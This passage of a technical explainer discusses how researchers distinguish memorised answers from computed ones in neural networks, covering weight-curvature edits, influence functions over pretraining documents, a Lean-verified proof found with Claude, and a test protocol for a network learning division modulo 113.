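| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most on facts that rarely appear in text. It fell by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives but barely changed on countries' largest cities.

When the edit made the model worse at mathematics, the mistake was often in the calculation itself. In one problem about sheep, the edited model followed the same steps as the original and wrote the correct final sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the result as 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorised its arithmetic, or its arithmetic may depend on a precise mechanism, such as rotation, that is rarely needed for ordinary text and that the edit would also damage. Merullo and colleagues say they can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

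They ran a clearer test on an image classifier, which they trained on ImageNet with 10% of the labels replaced at random, so they knew which labels it had to memorise. Before the edit, the network gave the wrong training label for 81.6% of the mislabelled photographs and the true class for 10.5%. Afterwards it gave the wrong label for 3.5% and the true class for 66.5%, and its accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network had therefore already learned general patterns that fitted most of the mislabelled photographs, but the memorised labels had been overriding them.

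The method works better for a whole model than for single examples. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds something similar for image generators, using curvature with respect to the images instead of the weights. Curvature could indicate that a generator had begun to memorise, but not how many copies of a particular image were in its training set.

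### Tracing answers to training documents

A model that retrieves an answer should depend heavily on the training documents that contain it, while a model that computes the answer may depend more on documents that explain the method. The direct test would be to remove a document, train the model again and see whether its answer changes, but nobody can do that for millions of documents. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated the effect with influence functions:

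influence ≈ *g*(answer) · *H*⁻¹ · *g*(document).

Here *g*(document) lists how much a small change in each parameter would raise the log-probability of the document, and *g*(answer) does the same for the answer. *H* is the curvature of the loss, which determines how far training on the document moves the parameters. The influence is high if that movement also makes the answer more likely.

"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" scored 5 million training documents by their influence on the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero.

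For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents in the sample that contained the answer to a step but weren't among the 500 most influential. This is weaker evidence of computation than it seems. If thousands of documents contain 3 × 7 = 21, each will have little influence, even if the model has stored the product.

Questions about the slope of a line between two points provide better evidence. A document that was influential for one pair of points also tended to be influential for others. Formulas or computer code for calculating slopes appeared among the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger. Few of these documents would help a model look up the answer for a particular pair of points.

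The sample covered only part of the training data, so it may have missed rare documents that mattered more. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple mathematics. They also ignored the effect of the later training that taught the models to follow instructions.

*Under the Influence* (2026) criticises studies of this kind for not explicitly checking that the highest-scoring examples have the properties relevant to the model's behaviour. This criticism is only partly fair to Ruis and colleagues, who searched the top documents for answers and methods. They also removed influential documents from a smaller, later stage of training, which reduced accuracy more than removing random documents did. But they couldn't do this for the original training data. *Under the Influence* tests influence functions on that stage, with a grammatical pattern or a fact as the known target. *Where's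 the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) applies them to grammar and checks the results by retraining, which took about 5,700 GPU hours.

### A proof that was not in the training data

We don't need to trace an answer if we know that no training document contained it. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

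The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the proof is correct. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written programs checked the steps. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a later version of about 76,000 lines passed the same kinds of checks.

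Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so Claude can't have retrieved the whole proof from its training data. This would be true even if the model had enough capacity to store every document ever written.

Luck isn't a plausible explanation either. Lean can reject an invalid step, but it doesn't show which of the countless valid steps lead towards the goal. To find a proof this long, the model needs a way of choosing promising steps that works on problems whose solutions it hasn't seen.

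But the proof doesn't show how it was found. It draws on published results, which Rubinstein lists in a guide to the proof, so Claude could have recalled many of the parts. Alpöge also steered the search towards a combination of two ideas that had already worked in a simpler setting. Lean checks the finished text and would accept it whether it came from one general strategy, thousands of narrow heuristics or a long process of trial and error.

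### A protocol for the division table

Suppose a network has trained on a random 6,328 of the 12,656 entries in the division table modulo 113 and gets all of those 6,328 right. We know the table's rule and every possible question, so we can combine three tests to show whether the network has a rule and whether it uses one.

A network can be tested on the half of the entries it wasn't trained on. The test should leave out divisions of zero and divisions by one, which a network can get right by learning two simple facts. Guessing gets about one in 113 of the remaining entries right.

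The network should score close to 100% on the held-out entries, because a list of the training entries and a rule about signs could already give a score of about 87.5%. If we know that 3/7 = 65, we also know that (−3)/(−7) = 65 and that (−3)/7 and 3/(−7) are both −65. Each held-out entry has three related entries like these, and that figure is the chance that at least one of them is in the training half. Each divisor should also be checked separately, since a network might have learned to divide by some numbers and not others.

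Even a perfect score doesn't show that the network works without a list of stored examples, because a program could combine such a list with a rule. It could multiply both numbers in a question by 2, then by 3, and so on, until it reached an entry in the list. Given 3/7, for example, it could use the answer stored for 6/14 or 9/21. Because these fractions are equal, it would answer almost every question correctly.

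**2. A copy trained on random labels** should do no better than chance on the other half of the questions. It has the same design, settings and training questions as the original, but each training answer is drawn at random from the 113 numbers. A score above chance would mean that something is wrong with the test.

The copy trained on random answers also shows how quickly this network can store a list. If the copy fits those answers as fast as the original fitted the true ones, the original's perfect training score is no evidence that it learned a rule. If the copy needs far longer, the original probably didn't store its answers one by one. Song and Ye explain immediate generalisation in the same way. Dropout should be off for both measurements.

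**3. Look for the procedure and intervene on it.** One candidate is the rotation method for addition, because division modulo 113 can be turned into subtraction. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113. For example, 3 is 3¹ and 7 is 3⁸, so

3/7 = 3^(1 − 8) = 3^(−7) = 3¹⁰⁵ = 65.

The exponents repeat after 112, so a network could represent each exponent as an angle and subtract the angles. (Zero isn't a power of 3, so it would need separate treatment.) Researchers could test for this by arranging the numbers by exponent and checking whether the network's internal values for them form a few regular waves.

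If the network uses these angles to compute its answers, changing them should change the answers predictably. Modulo 113, the divisor 7 is 3⁸. Turning its angles forward by one exponent, at every frequency the network uses, turns it into 3⁹, which is 21. The network's answer should then change from 65, which is 3/7, to 97, which is 3/21. If 3/21 was not in the training half, the network can't have taken 97 from a stored entry for that question. The same intervention on the copy trained on random labels should produce the correct quotient no more often than chance.

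Finally, remove the waves from the original network and test both halves again:

| Score on the other half before removal | Effect of removing the waves | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near chance | No waves to remove | The network answers from a list |
| Near 100% | Both halves fall to chance | The network answers by rotation |
| Near 100% | Only the other half falls to chance | The network has a rule and a list of training answers |
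| Near 100% | Neither half falls | The network can use some other procedure |

A network that scores near chance may still have learned a rule, because stored answers can hide it, as they did in Liu and Lu's networks. If a network scores near 100% but has no waves, it has still learned a rule, and the next step is to look for a different procedure.
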